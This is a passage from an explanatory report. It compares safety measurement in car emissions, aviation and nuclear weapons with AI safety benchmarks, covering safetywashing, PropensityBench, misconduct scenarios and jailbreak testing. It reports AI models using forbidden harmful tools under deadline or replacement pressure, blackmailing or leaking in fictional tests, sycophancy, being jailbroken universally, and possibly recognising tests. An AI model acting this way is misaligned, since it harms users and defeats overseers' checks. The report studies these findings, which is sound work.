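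On the road, one of the two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxide, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The limit was 0.07 grams per mile, so at its worst the first car emitted about 2.5 grams per mile, roughly 70% of what a typical car emitted before emission controls. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed at or near the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator, the Air Resources Board, tested them on rollers in its laboratory.

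The researchers had not found the cause of the excess emissions. California's regulator and EPA pressed Volkswagen for an explanation, and the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It then recalled cars for a software update, but the regulator tested updated cars and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a *defeat device* only when the authorities refused to approve its 2016 diesels. EPA announced the violation in September 2015.

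The device was software in the engine's computer. It recognised the official test from signals such as steering position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The test is done on rollers, so the wheels turn while the steering wheel hardly moves. During the test the software ran the emission controls fully, and at other times it weakened them. (AI models that can recognise a test pose a related problem.) Volkswagen eventually said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software, and Jacobsen and colleagues put the payments in the American scandal at $22 billion.

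### Cheating and legal tuning

Volkswagen's software was illegal, but it was only part of the European problem. Engineers can also make a car pollute more on the road than in the test without software that recognises the test, by tuning the emission controls to work well at the speeds, loads and temperatures the test covers and less well elsewhere. European law banned defeat devices but allowed manufacturers to reduce emission controls when necessary to protect the engine. Many manufacturers relied on this exception to weaken the controls in cool weather. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the exception narrowly in rulings in 2020 and 2022, which meant that some tuning companies had defended as legal was illegal.

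Franco and colleagues combined road tests of 15 diesel cars from six manufacturers, including the three West Virginia cars, and found average emissions of 7.1 times the Euro 6 limit. The two worst cars each emitted more than 24 times the limit, but the simple average for the other 13 was still about 4.4 times. Much of the excess came in bursts of a few seconds, usually during ordinary driving such as going uphill or pulling away from a standstill. The best car met the limit on the road, so the necessary technology already existed.

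A car that emits more on the road than in the test pollutes the air just as much whether the gap comes from cheating or legal tuning, but the remedies differ. Prosecutors can punish a company for using a defeat device, but regulators have to change the test or the law to address legal tuning.

### Testing on the road

In September 2017 the EU began requiring an on-road test with portable instruments for newly approved types of car. The first road limit was 168 mg/km, 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and it later fell to 120. The European Court of Auditors notes that the initial proposal was 128, so the 168 limit was a concession. Still, a car that just met it would emit 63% less than the average early Euro 6 diesel in the roadside data.

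The road test appears to have worked. TU Dresden (2025), using roadside measurements taken across Europe between 2013 and 2023, reports that the change finally brought diesel cars' nitrogen oxide emissions into line with requirements. These measurements are stronger evidence than passing the new test, because they were taken in everyday traffic. Manufacturers could still tune cars to the new test, and ICCT warned when it was introduced that it did not cover all normal driving. But it covered a much wider range of conditions than the laboratory test, which made it harder for a car to be clean only when tested.

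A better instrument in the old laboratory would still have missed the gap, because the Volkswagens really were clean there. The West Virginia researchers found it because they measured the same pollutant under different conditions, and because neither they nor ICCT was selling the cars. EU rules now let interested third parties run emission tests too.

Fixing the test did little to cut emissions from cars already on the road. Manufacturers recalled more than 10 million of them, but the limited data available to the European Court of Auditors suggest that the recalls had only a small effect on nitrogen oxide emissions. The auditors expected city air to take many years to improve because so many older diesels were still in use.

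## Accidents with aircraft and nuclear weapons

Nearly every flight lands safely, and no known accident has caused a nuclear explosion. Improving the safety of aircraft and nuclear weapons therefore means making a rare event rarer, which is harder to measure than car pollution, since an instrument can measure the exhaust of any passing car. Engineers made both technologies safer while keeping them functional, although the military sometimes prioritized its weapons' performance over their safety.

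### Airliners

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024), whose results appear in MIT News' *Study*, estimated the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world would be killed in an accident or a deliberate attack.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Times safer than in 1968–77 |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | 1 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 3.7 |
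| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 7.7 |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 23 |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 39 |

The risk of death per boarding fell by about 7% a year, or by half every decade. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and 4.5 billion in 2019, roughly 14 times as many. The risk per boarding fell by more than a factor of 14, so total deaths fell too, which counts as absolute decoupling.

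Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three tiers by aviation safety record. In 2018–22, the risk of death per boarding was 36.5 times higher in the bottom tier than in the top one. The bottom tier had about one death in 2.2 million boardings, which is close to the world average around the year 2000.

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million. This rate has hardly changed in a decade. IATA's *Safety Report* (2026) gives an average of 1.31 for the last ten years and 1.27 for the last five. But fatal accidents became rarer, from one in 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one in 5.6 million in 2021–25. Most of the accidents counted were less serious, such as tail strikes and landing-gear failures. An event can qualify if the damage exceeds $1 million, and IATA has not adjusted that threshold for inflation since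 2005, so some accidents now count that would once have fallen below it.

Barnett credits collision-avoidance systems, training, and the work of regulators and investigators, though his paper concentrates on measuring the trend. A regulator has to certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Under American and European rules, any failure that would destroy the aircraft must be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may be able to cause it. Manufacturers therefore install duplicate hydraulic systems, computers and sensors, so that if one fails, another still works.

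An international treaty requires the country where an aircraft crashes to investigate, to prevent another crash rather than to assign blame. In the United States, the investigators work for a separate agency from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the rules, so they can criticise the FAA as freely as they criticise an airline. Airlines must report serious incidents, and pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially. Airlines also pool data from flight recorders, which can reveal a hazard before it kills anyone. Regulators can then order a repair to every aircraft of the affected type.

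IATA found that countries completed only 63% of the required investigation reports for aircraft accidents in 2019–23, and African countries completed only 19%. It also reports that airlines on its audit register had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. However, well-run airlines may be more likely to seek an audit, so the difference does not show how much auditing helps.

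### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is a version of an older airliner with larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software, called MCAS, to push it back down. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In October 2018 a false reading caused the software to repeatedly force down the nose of a Lion Air flight until it crashed. In March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crashes killed 346 people.

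The rule against single faults should have prevented this, but it applies only to failures that the manufacturer classes as catastrophic. Boeing had put a false activation of MCAS in a lower class because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. Volkswagen had to cheat on its regulator's test, whereas the FAA had authorised Boeing's own employees to approve much of the design on its behalf. Boeing also made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and important FAA staff didn't know.

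The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became safer, so delegation alone can't explain the failure. But in this case nobody independent of Boeing checked the assumption about pilots, and Boeing wanted to avoid delays and expensive pilot training. The FAA also reacted slowly to the first crash. It estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed, but it let the aircraft keep flying, with a warning to pilots, while Boeing worked on the software. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft after the second crash, and the American grounding lasted 20 months.

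The two crashes are hard to see in the world figures. Both happened in 2018–22, the safest period in the table, so a global average can improve while a new model is dangerous. Barnett and Reig Torra must have counted both crashes in the bottom tier of countries, since the upper two tiers together had only 153 passenger deaths. Part of the bottom tier's poor record is therefore due to an aircraft that an American company designed and an American regulator approved.

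### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon must always explode when the proper authority orders it and never explode otherwise. Weaver explains in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that these two requirements conflict, because any switch that prevents an accident can also fail when the weapon is used. In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia, the American laboratory responsible for integrating the parts of a warhead, wanted missile warheads to have a switch that would close only in flight. The Army objected that the switch would make the warheads less reliable.

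Early bombs were fairly safe because crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule until shortly before use. In the late 1950s, designers began to seal the material inside the weapon, which made it quicker to use and suitable for missiles. After that change, only switches and similar devices kept an accident from becoming a nuclear explosion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered the probability of such an explosion a "negligible factor", according to the National Security Archive.

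In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One came down by parachute with little damage. The Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013) quotes a 1969 memo by Parker Jones of Sandia, who found that one of this bomb's four safety mechanisms did not work in the air and that the break-up had defeated two others. That left one low-voltage switch to prevent a detonation. Jones also knew of bombers that had flown with this switch in the armed position because of shorted wires or human error.

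Five years later a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosive in two of the bomber's four bombs went off on impact and scattered radioactive material, and the United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. In January 1968 another B-52 carrying four bombs crashed and burned near Thule, Greenland, contaminating the sea ice. Both accidents happened during a programme that kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock, which the government cancelled the day after the Thule crash.

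In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, set limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion. The table lists them as quoted in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990). The first two limits apply before the weapon receives the signal that prepares it for arming.

| Situation | Limit |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | 1 in a billion per warhead lifetime |
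| Abnormal conditions, such as a fire or crash | 1 in a million per exposure or accident |
| The conventional explosive detonates at any one point | 1 in a million chance of a nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT |

These limits were far stricter than earlier proposals. One Defense Department study had assumed that the public would accept nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters, and recommended a limit of one accidental explosion in 125 years for atomic bombs. Walske's wording also settled a disagreement among officials about whether a stated probability referred to one weapon or all of them, and to a year or a lifetime.

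### How a warhead resists an accident

The last limit in the table is called *one-point safety*. In most warheads, a layer of conventional explosive surrounds the plutonium and has to detonate at several points almost simultaneously to squeeze it evenly. A bullet or a crash would normally set off the explosive at one point, which squeezes the plutonium unevenly. Designers must choose the shape and materials so that a detonation at one point produces almost no nuclear yield, without relying on a separate safety device. The conventional explosion can still scatter plutonium, as it did at Palomares.

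The electrical parts need separate protection. When Sandia engineers heated and damaged circuit boards, the boards behaved unpredictably. They melted and shorted, and impacts forced switches closed. In 1972 Sandia developed a system called *enhanced nuclear detonation safety*, which puts the parts that trigger the explosion behind barriers that keep out stray energy. Arming signals can pass only through two *strong links*, switches that should stay off even in a severe accident. One turns on only when it receives a complex code that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce, and the other only when it detects the motion of a normal flight.

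A long enough fire could destroy even a strong link, so the warhead also contains *weak links*. These are parts, such as capacitors, that the weapon needs in order to explode and that fail at a lower temperature than the strong links. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) compares them to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to melt long before the steel head does.

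Drell and colleagues report that tests and analysis support a failure rate of less than one in 1,000 for a single strong link. The rate at which two links both fail is then less than one in a million, but only if their failures are independent. If one accident in 100,000 crushed the warhead in a way that defeated both links, the combined failure rate would be about 11 in a million, or 11 times Walske's limit.

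Strong links protect against accidents but not against a thief or a rogue officer who can supply the right signals. To guard against such people, the United States began fitting weapons with *permissive action links* in the early 1960s. These locks prevent arming until someone enters a code held by higher command. Drell and colleagues were satisfied with the locks on Air Force missiles and bombs. However, they pointed out that a submarine crew needed an outside order to launch its missiles but could physically launch them without an outside code.

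### Slow replacement and smaller arsenals

The new electrical system entered service in 1977, but by the start of 1990 only 52% of American weapons had it. The others did not meet the limits that Walske had set 22 years earlier. Refitting them would have been expensive, so the government mostly left them in service until it replaced or modernised each type. From 1974 onwards, there were several warnings that a fire aboard a parked bomber carrying the SRAM-A missile might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The Air Force kept the missile on alert until June 1990, when the defense secretary withdrew it after the concern became public.

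Some new weapons also lacked the best safety features. Since 1979 the United States had been using an *insensitive* explosive, which detonates on impact only at about 1,200 miles per hour, compared with about 100 for conventional explosive. But it holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound. Using it in the Navy's Trident II missile would have meant reducing the missile's range by about 10%, removing one of its eight warheads or making the warheads less powerful. The Navy chose the conventional explosive, and its new warhead entered service in 1990.

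The expected number of accidental nuclear explosions in a year is

number of weapons × accidents per weapon × probability that an accident causes a nuclear explosion

Strong links and one-point safety reduce the last term. Ending the airborne patrols reduced the middle term immediately, while the new electrical system took decades to spread. Kidder (1991) reports in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* that 84% of recorded American accidents with nuclear weapons involved aircraft.

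Arms control limits the number of weapons. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the world had about 70,000 warheads at the peak in 1986 and has about 12,000 now, including retired ones awaiting dismantling. The American stockpile fell from 31,255 in 1967 to 3,748 in 2023. Treaties account for part of the decline, although several limited missiles and deployed warheads rather than total stockpiles, and governments made other cuts on their own. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

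Retiring the oldest types of warhead first can improve a stockpile's average safety, though it doesn't make the remaining warheads any safer. Kidder considered retiring old warheads a key part of making the stockpile safer. The Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy group, later judged in *Nuclear Weapons Safety* that retirements had largely resolved the concerns of Drell and colleagues. Smaller arsenals also limit the destruction in a war, whereas even perfect safety switches (strong links) don't reduce the damage a warhead does when someone uses it deliberately.

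### What the records can prove

Airlines made about 172 million flights in 2021–25, and IATA's rate implies about 31 fatal accidents among them. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between one in 4 million and one in 8 million flights. That range is narrow enough to show that flying is much safer than it was in the 1970s, but a single year has too few accidents to show much. The five-year rate would produce about seven fatal accidents a year. There was one in 2023, seven in 2024 and eight in 2025, so the increase since 2023 is better explained by an unusually lucky 2023 than by declining safety.

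No accident has caused a nuclear explosion, but this is consistent with many different rates of explosion per accident. If each accident has a probability *p* of causing an explosion, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent accidents is about e^(−*pn*). This chance falls to 5% when *pn* is 3, so a record of no explosions rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/*n*. The Pentagon has confirmed 32 accidents, and that many without an explosion rules out rates above about 9%. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Even if every one had been a severe test, the record would only rule out rates above one in 400. Showing this way that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million accidents without an explosion.

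The old record also provides little evidence about modern warheads. Weaver dates the latest American nuclear weapon accident to 1980, only three years after the new electrical system entered service, so real accidents have hardly tested it. A new type of airliner has a similar problem at first. It would need about 17 million flights without a fatal accident to show that it was at least as safe as the current average, and the 737 MAX had its first crash after 17 months in service. Regulators have to approve a new aircraft based largely on tests and analysis, but airlines then fly it often enough to expose a serious mistake quickly.

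Estimates of warhead safety have to rely almost entirely on analysis. Engineers test parts, simulate accidents and multiply the failure rates of separate safety features. Drell and colleagues thought this analysis was worth doing, but considered it physically impossible to confirm risk limits such as one in a million for every contingency. In the late 1980s, faster computers allowed the weapons laboratories to simulate accidental detonations in three dimensions instead of two. The new simulations showed that some existing warheads had a higher risk of an unintended nuclear explosion than the laboratories had believed.

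## Safety benchmarks compared with general capability

Nobody counts AI accidents as thoroughly as airlines count crashes, so researchers mostly measure safety with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A model may score higher on a safety benchmark simply because it has become better at answering questions. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a way to check for this by comparing how models rank on safety and on general capability. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

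### How the comparison works

The method starts with a table of scores, with one row for each model and one column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and tests of common sense. The columns have different averages and spreads, so Ren and colleagues subtracted each column's mean and divided by its standard deviation. An entry of +1 means the model scored one standard deviation above the average on that benchmark.

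Next, *principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model:

capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

Each *z* is a normalised benchmark score, and the squares of the weights *w* add up to 1. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this sum, the *first principal component*, works as a general score. If all 12 weights were equal, a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score √12, or about 3.5. The actual scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen chat model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The component explained 70.8% of the variance in benchmark scores across 26 chat models and 78.3% across 27 base models, which lack the training that turns a model into an assistant.

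The last step compares rankings. Ren and colleagues reversed some safety scores so that higher always meant safer, and then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between each safety score and the capability score. When there are no ties, the formula is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and *ρ* is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Ren and colleagues call this figure the *capabilities correlation* and give it as a percentage. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite rankings give −100%.

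For comparison, they note that mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American university admission tests, correlate at about 81.5%. Their capability benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with general capability at around that level is about as closely related to it as one capability benchmark is to another. They treat correlations below 40% as low.

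The study is more useful today for its method than for its exact numbers. All 26 chat models had downloadable weights, and they are now old. The newest came out in spring 2024, before the first reasoning models. They also ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and such a wide range tends to produce higher correlations than a comparison of a single year's leading models would.

### What the 2024 comparison found

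The table gives the main results for chat models.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Answers questions written to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Picks the truth over common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
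| AdvGLUE | Copes with typos and misleading rewording | 65.5% |
| GCG | Resists jailbreaks that a computer search produced | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| TAP | Resists jailbreaks that another model wrote | −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
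| WMDP, chemical | Lacks knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81.1% |
| WMDP, cyber | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% |
| WMDP, biological | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied correlated strongly with capability. ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with the capability score than MATH did (61.5%), even though MATH was one of the 12 benchmarks that made up that score. Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison using training compute, which they could estimate for 21 of the chat models, and the high correlations barely changed.

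The benchmarks with high correlations mostly test whether a model knows the right answer, while several of those with low or negative correlations test what it does. Tests of rule-following show a similar pattern, with a correlation of 57.8% for simple instructions such as a word limit and 16.1% when a user tried to trick the model into breaking a rule. Ren and colleagues also suggest this distinction between knowledge and conduct, but warn against relying on it without measurement. Small changes in a test can greatly change the correlation. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, has one set of questions where the text doesn't say which person did something, and another where it does. The correlation was −37.3% for the first set and 76.8% for the second, which is largely a reading test. Google nevertheless reported results on the second set as a safety measure for its Gemma models.

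WMDP is a multiple-choice exam on hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and a model gets a higher safety score by answering more questions incorrectly. A model that knows more science will nearly always get a lower safety score, so the weapons results are almost inevitable, even though they look alarming. The exam measures a dangerous capability and does not test any safeguard that might stop a user from accessing it.

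The negative correlations for conduct deserve more attention, but they also have weaknesses. MACHIAVELLI scores hardly differed between models, and a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, so the more capable models may have behaved only slightly worse. The sycophancy result is stronger. It was almost the same for base models (−65.6%), so training models to be assistants can't fully explain it. But a very weak model may fail to identify the user's beliefs, which would make its answers look independent.

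With only 26 models, the jailbreak correlations are too uncertain to show a decline in safety. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval for human-written jailbreaks at roughly −64% to +11%. Even that range assumes the models are independent, but eight of the 26 were versions of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5. The results show only that the more capable models of 2024 were not clearly harder to jailbreak.

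### Accuracy hidden in a calibration score

Calibration is the clearest case of a safety score that partly measures capability. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. This matters for safety because people need to know when to check a model's work.

Researchers often measure calibration with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the probabilities a model gives and what turns out to be true. Lower is better. Ren and colleagues show that for a model's chosen answers, it splits into two parts:

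Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

where *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p* is how often it is right when it states that confidence. The first part is the calibration error, squared. The second part, which statisticians call refinement, shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, however well or badly it judges its own confidence.

Suppose model A always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, so the first part of its Brier score is zero, and the whole score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model B always claims 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time. Its Brier score is 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.098, which is far better than A's. But B is overconfident, so someone who used the Brier score to choose the better-calibrated model would choose the wrong one.

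The same thing happens with real models. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, while calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%. These correlations are with accuracy rather than the capability score, and both measures are reversed so that higher is better. The Brier score mostly measures accuracy when models differ in ability, but it can still be useful for comparing two training methods on a single model, where accuracy stays about the same.

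### What a high correlation can mean

The Brier score is an easy case because algebra shows how it depends on accuracy. Most benchmarks have no such formula, and a high correlation with general capability has at least two plausible explanations.

A benchmark used in safety research may actually measure capability. Researchers have used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to study how people might supervise a system that knows more than they do. Its capabilities correlation is 77.7%. A model that scores higher on GPQA knows more science, but its score doesn't show whether anyone can supervise it. A developer who presented the higher score as progress on supervision would be safetywashing.

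The other reading is that capability does make systems safer in some respects. Many harms come from mistakes, and a model that knows a folk remedy doesn't work is less likely to recommend it. TruthfulQA scores would then track capability because knowledge prevents this kind of harm, which should become less common as models improve, even if nobody works on it. Ren and colleagues accept this possibility. They argue that if a benchmark measures something that matters for safety and also rises with capability, safety researchers should work on other problems, because this one will probably shrink without them.

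Both explanations are probably right for different benchmarks, and partly right for some. A correlation between two test scores can't separate them, because neither score is a count of harm. That would take evidence on whether the more capable models actually mislead fewer users. TruthfulQA also leaves out a kind of harm that knowledge doesn't prevent, since a model can know the truth and state something else. (Newer tests try to measure that kind of dishonesty directly.)

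A model that knows more can make fewer mistakes but be more dangerous if misused. The growth in knowledge that raised TruthfulQA scores also raised scores on the weapons exam.

### Conduct under pressure

Measuring conduct separately from ability requires tasks in which a model could easily do either the right or the wrong thing. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 979 such scenarios in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gathering resources). Each scenario gives a model a job and two simulated tools that would do it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and explain what damage it would do.

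The safe tool always returns an error, and the model is told that the fault lies in the software behind the tool, not in anything the model did. The model then receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages that apply one of six types of pressure, such as a closing deadline, financial losses or a threat to replace the model. Combining the scenarios with these types of pressure gives 5,874 tasks. The score is the share of tasks in which the model ever uses the harmful tool, averaged over the four subjects.

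Across 12 models, the average score was 18.6% without pressure and 46.9% with it. Under pressure, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score, 10.5%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 79.0%. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, they answered "no" over 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rules can't explain these failures. o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though the warning about its consequences stayed the same.

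Sehwag and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The correlation was about 0.10, and they concluded that a model's tendency to misuse tools was largely independent of its capability. The paper is inconsistent about whether the 0.10 is a correlation with safety or with misuse, but it is close to zero either way.

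Twelve models are too few to establish independence, however. The approximate 95% interval around the correlation of 0.10 runs from −0.50 to +0.64, so the true correlation could be fairly strong in either direction. The capability measure is also debatable. Ren and colleagues classed an earlier version of the same website as a benchmark for alignment with human preferences, and it correlated only 62.1% with their capability score.

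PropensityBench also deliberately blocks every safe way to finish the task. This is sensible for measuring propensity, but it excludes one way capability might improve safety. In ordinary work, a better engineer with a broken tool can often fix it or find another safe route, and so is never tempted to break a rule. The score therefore doesn't measure how often a more capable model would run out of safe options.

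### Too few models

Small samples can also suggest relationships that don't exist. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels them safe or unsafe. AgentHarm tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks, and InjecAgent tests whether it obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the text it reads. Only five models completed the fourth, AgentDojo, which was too few to compare.

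Among the first seven models, those that were better at recognising harmless records in R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. The correlation was −0.64, but on 18 models it was +0.02. Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18 and found that a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. About that many would do so by chance if the two scores were unrelated.

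When Wang and colleagues scored the models on random halves of these benchmarks, the models ranked in nearly the same order on both halves, so each model's score was fairly precise. More questions wouldn't have solved the problem, because there were still only seven models to compare.

They also compared several outcomes with a simpler measure of capability, the average of standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA. One outcome was misconduct in fictional scenarios that gave a model the chance to blackmail someone or leak confidential information. Across 21 models, capability correlated at −0.44 with safe behaviour in these scenarios, so more capable models seemed to behave worse. The correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers added 19 models, for a total of 40, and it was +0.07 among the 19 new models alone.

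The data are too uncertain to show that the link no longer holds for newer models. The 95% interval for the original figure ran from −0.85 to +0.09, so there may never have been a link. The interval for the change also includes zero. Wang and colleagues planned the larger sample after seeing the first results, and its 40 models include the original 21, so the second figure isn't an independent test of the first.

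A comparison within the original group is more informative. Among the 20 models with both scores, capability correlated at +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and at −0.41 with safe behaviour in the misconduct scenarios. The interval for the difference between these correlations excludes zero by a wide margin. Whatever the exact link between capability and misconduct, greater capability helped these models complete tasks much more reliably than it helped them behave well. Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the customer-service test on the larger group, so nobody knows whether the contrast would hold there.

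### When the scoring hides a relationship

A low correlation can also come from the test itself. If most models get full marks, the test can't rank them, and the correlation shrinks towards zero. When Wang and colleagues tried to jailbreak 22 models with one well-known role-play prompt, 11 refused every request. They switched to the average score over three prompts, and no model got full marks.

A safety benchmark's correlation with capability also depends on how answers are scored. R-Judge's usual score, *F1*, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that labels every record unsafe would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. F1 had a correlation of +0.76 with MMLU. Specificity, the share of harmless records that a model labels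 correctly, had a correlation of only +0.16 when calculated from the same answers.

A model can also score as safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. The safest of the 18 models by this measure was Llama-3.1-8B, which got about 30% on GPQA, where guessing would get 25%. The same model gave usable output on only 116 of 300 InjecAgent tests. Its resistance to attack is 12% if the other 184 count as successful attacks, and 74% if they count as safe. Scores like these make weak models look better than they are, which could falsely suggest that safety declines as capability rises.

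These faults don't explain every low correlation. After adjustment for capability, AgentHarm scores still had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test, which would be unlikely if both scores were mostly noise. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so the correlation suggests that models of similar capability really do differ in their willingness to help. The estimate is based on only 19 models, and its interval is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97 after allowing for similarities between models from the same company.

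### Differences between companies

How much effort companies choose to put into safety can hide an effect of capability or look like one. For example, Ren and colleagues tested 63 image classifiers and found a correlation of −41.8% between robustness to one kind of attack and ordinary accuracy. But most of these classifiers were copies of a few network designs, trained with different amounts of protection against attack, and such protection usually lowers accuracy somewhat. The negative correlation therefore probably reflects how much protection the trainers chose, rather than any tendency of better classifiers to be fragile.

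Language models from different companies also differ widely in safety. In PropensityBench, the three Google models used the harmful tool in 68 to 79% of tasks, compared with 11 to 46% for the four OpenAI models. In the larger group that Wang and colleagues tested, three models with similar capability scores had very different safety scores in the misconduct scenarios: 0.99 for OpenAI's o3-mini, 0.70 for xAI's Grok-4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3. After adjusting for capability, differences between companies explained about 34% of the remaining variation in misconduct and 57% in jailbreak resistance.

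The table shows the correlation between capability and safety within each company that had at least four models.

| Company | Models | Avoiding misconduct | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |

More capable models were safer on both tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, but less safe at Google, Meta and Mistral. The average across all six companies, weighted by number of models, is −0.14 for misconduct and +0.26 for jailbreaks. An average can therefore be near zero even when more capable models are safer at some companies and less safe at others.

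Each row has far too few models to rank the companies. Four models will fall into perfect ascending or descending order by chance one time in 12, so Mistral's −1.00 is weak evidence. The figures also don't prove that effort causes the differences. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge rather than skill as an agent, so models with equal scores may differ in other abilities that matter for safety. Companies also differ in their training data, their customers and the requests they want their models to accept.

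Still, a model's capability was a poor guide to how safely it behaved in these tests. o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 were similarly capable but behaved differently. A buyer comparing the two would have learned much more from testing their behavior directly than from comparing their capability.

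## Protection against misuse

Someone who wants help with a weapon can ask questions that aren't in a benchmark and keep trying until an attempt works. People who test safeguards therefore often play the attacker and record how long they take to succeed. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this for most of the leading developers. Its testers look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works on a wide range of harmful requests, because building a weapon takes many steps and one harmful answer rarely helps much.

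### How long safeguards hold

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Defeating the second system's safeguards required a new attack and took over 7 hours, about 40 times the effort. But AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems answered almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

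Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the time needed also varies for other reasons. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives approximate times from the AISI team that Davies leads.

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, two kinds of request | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
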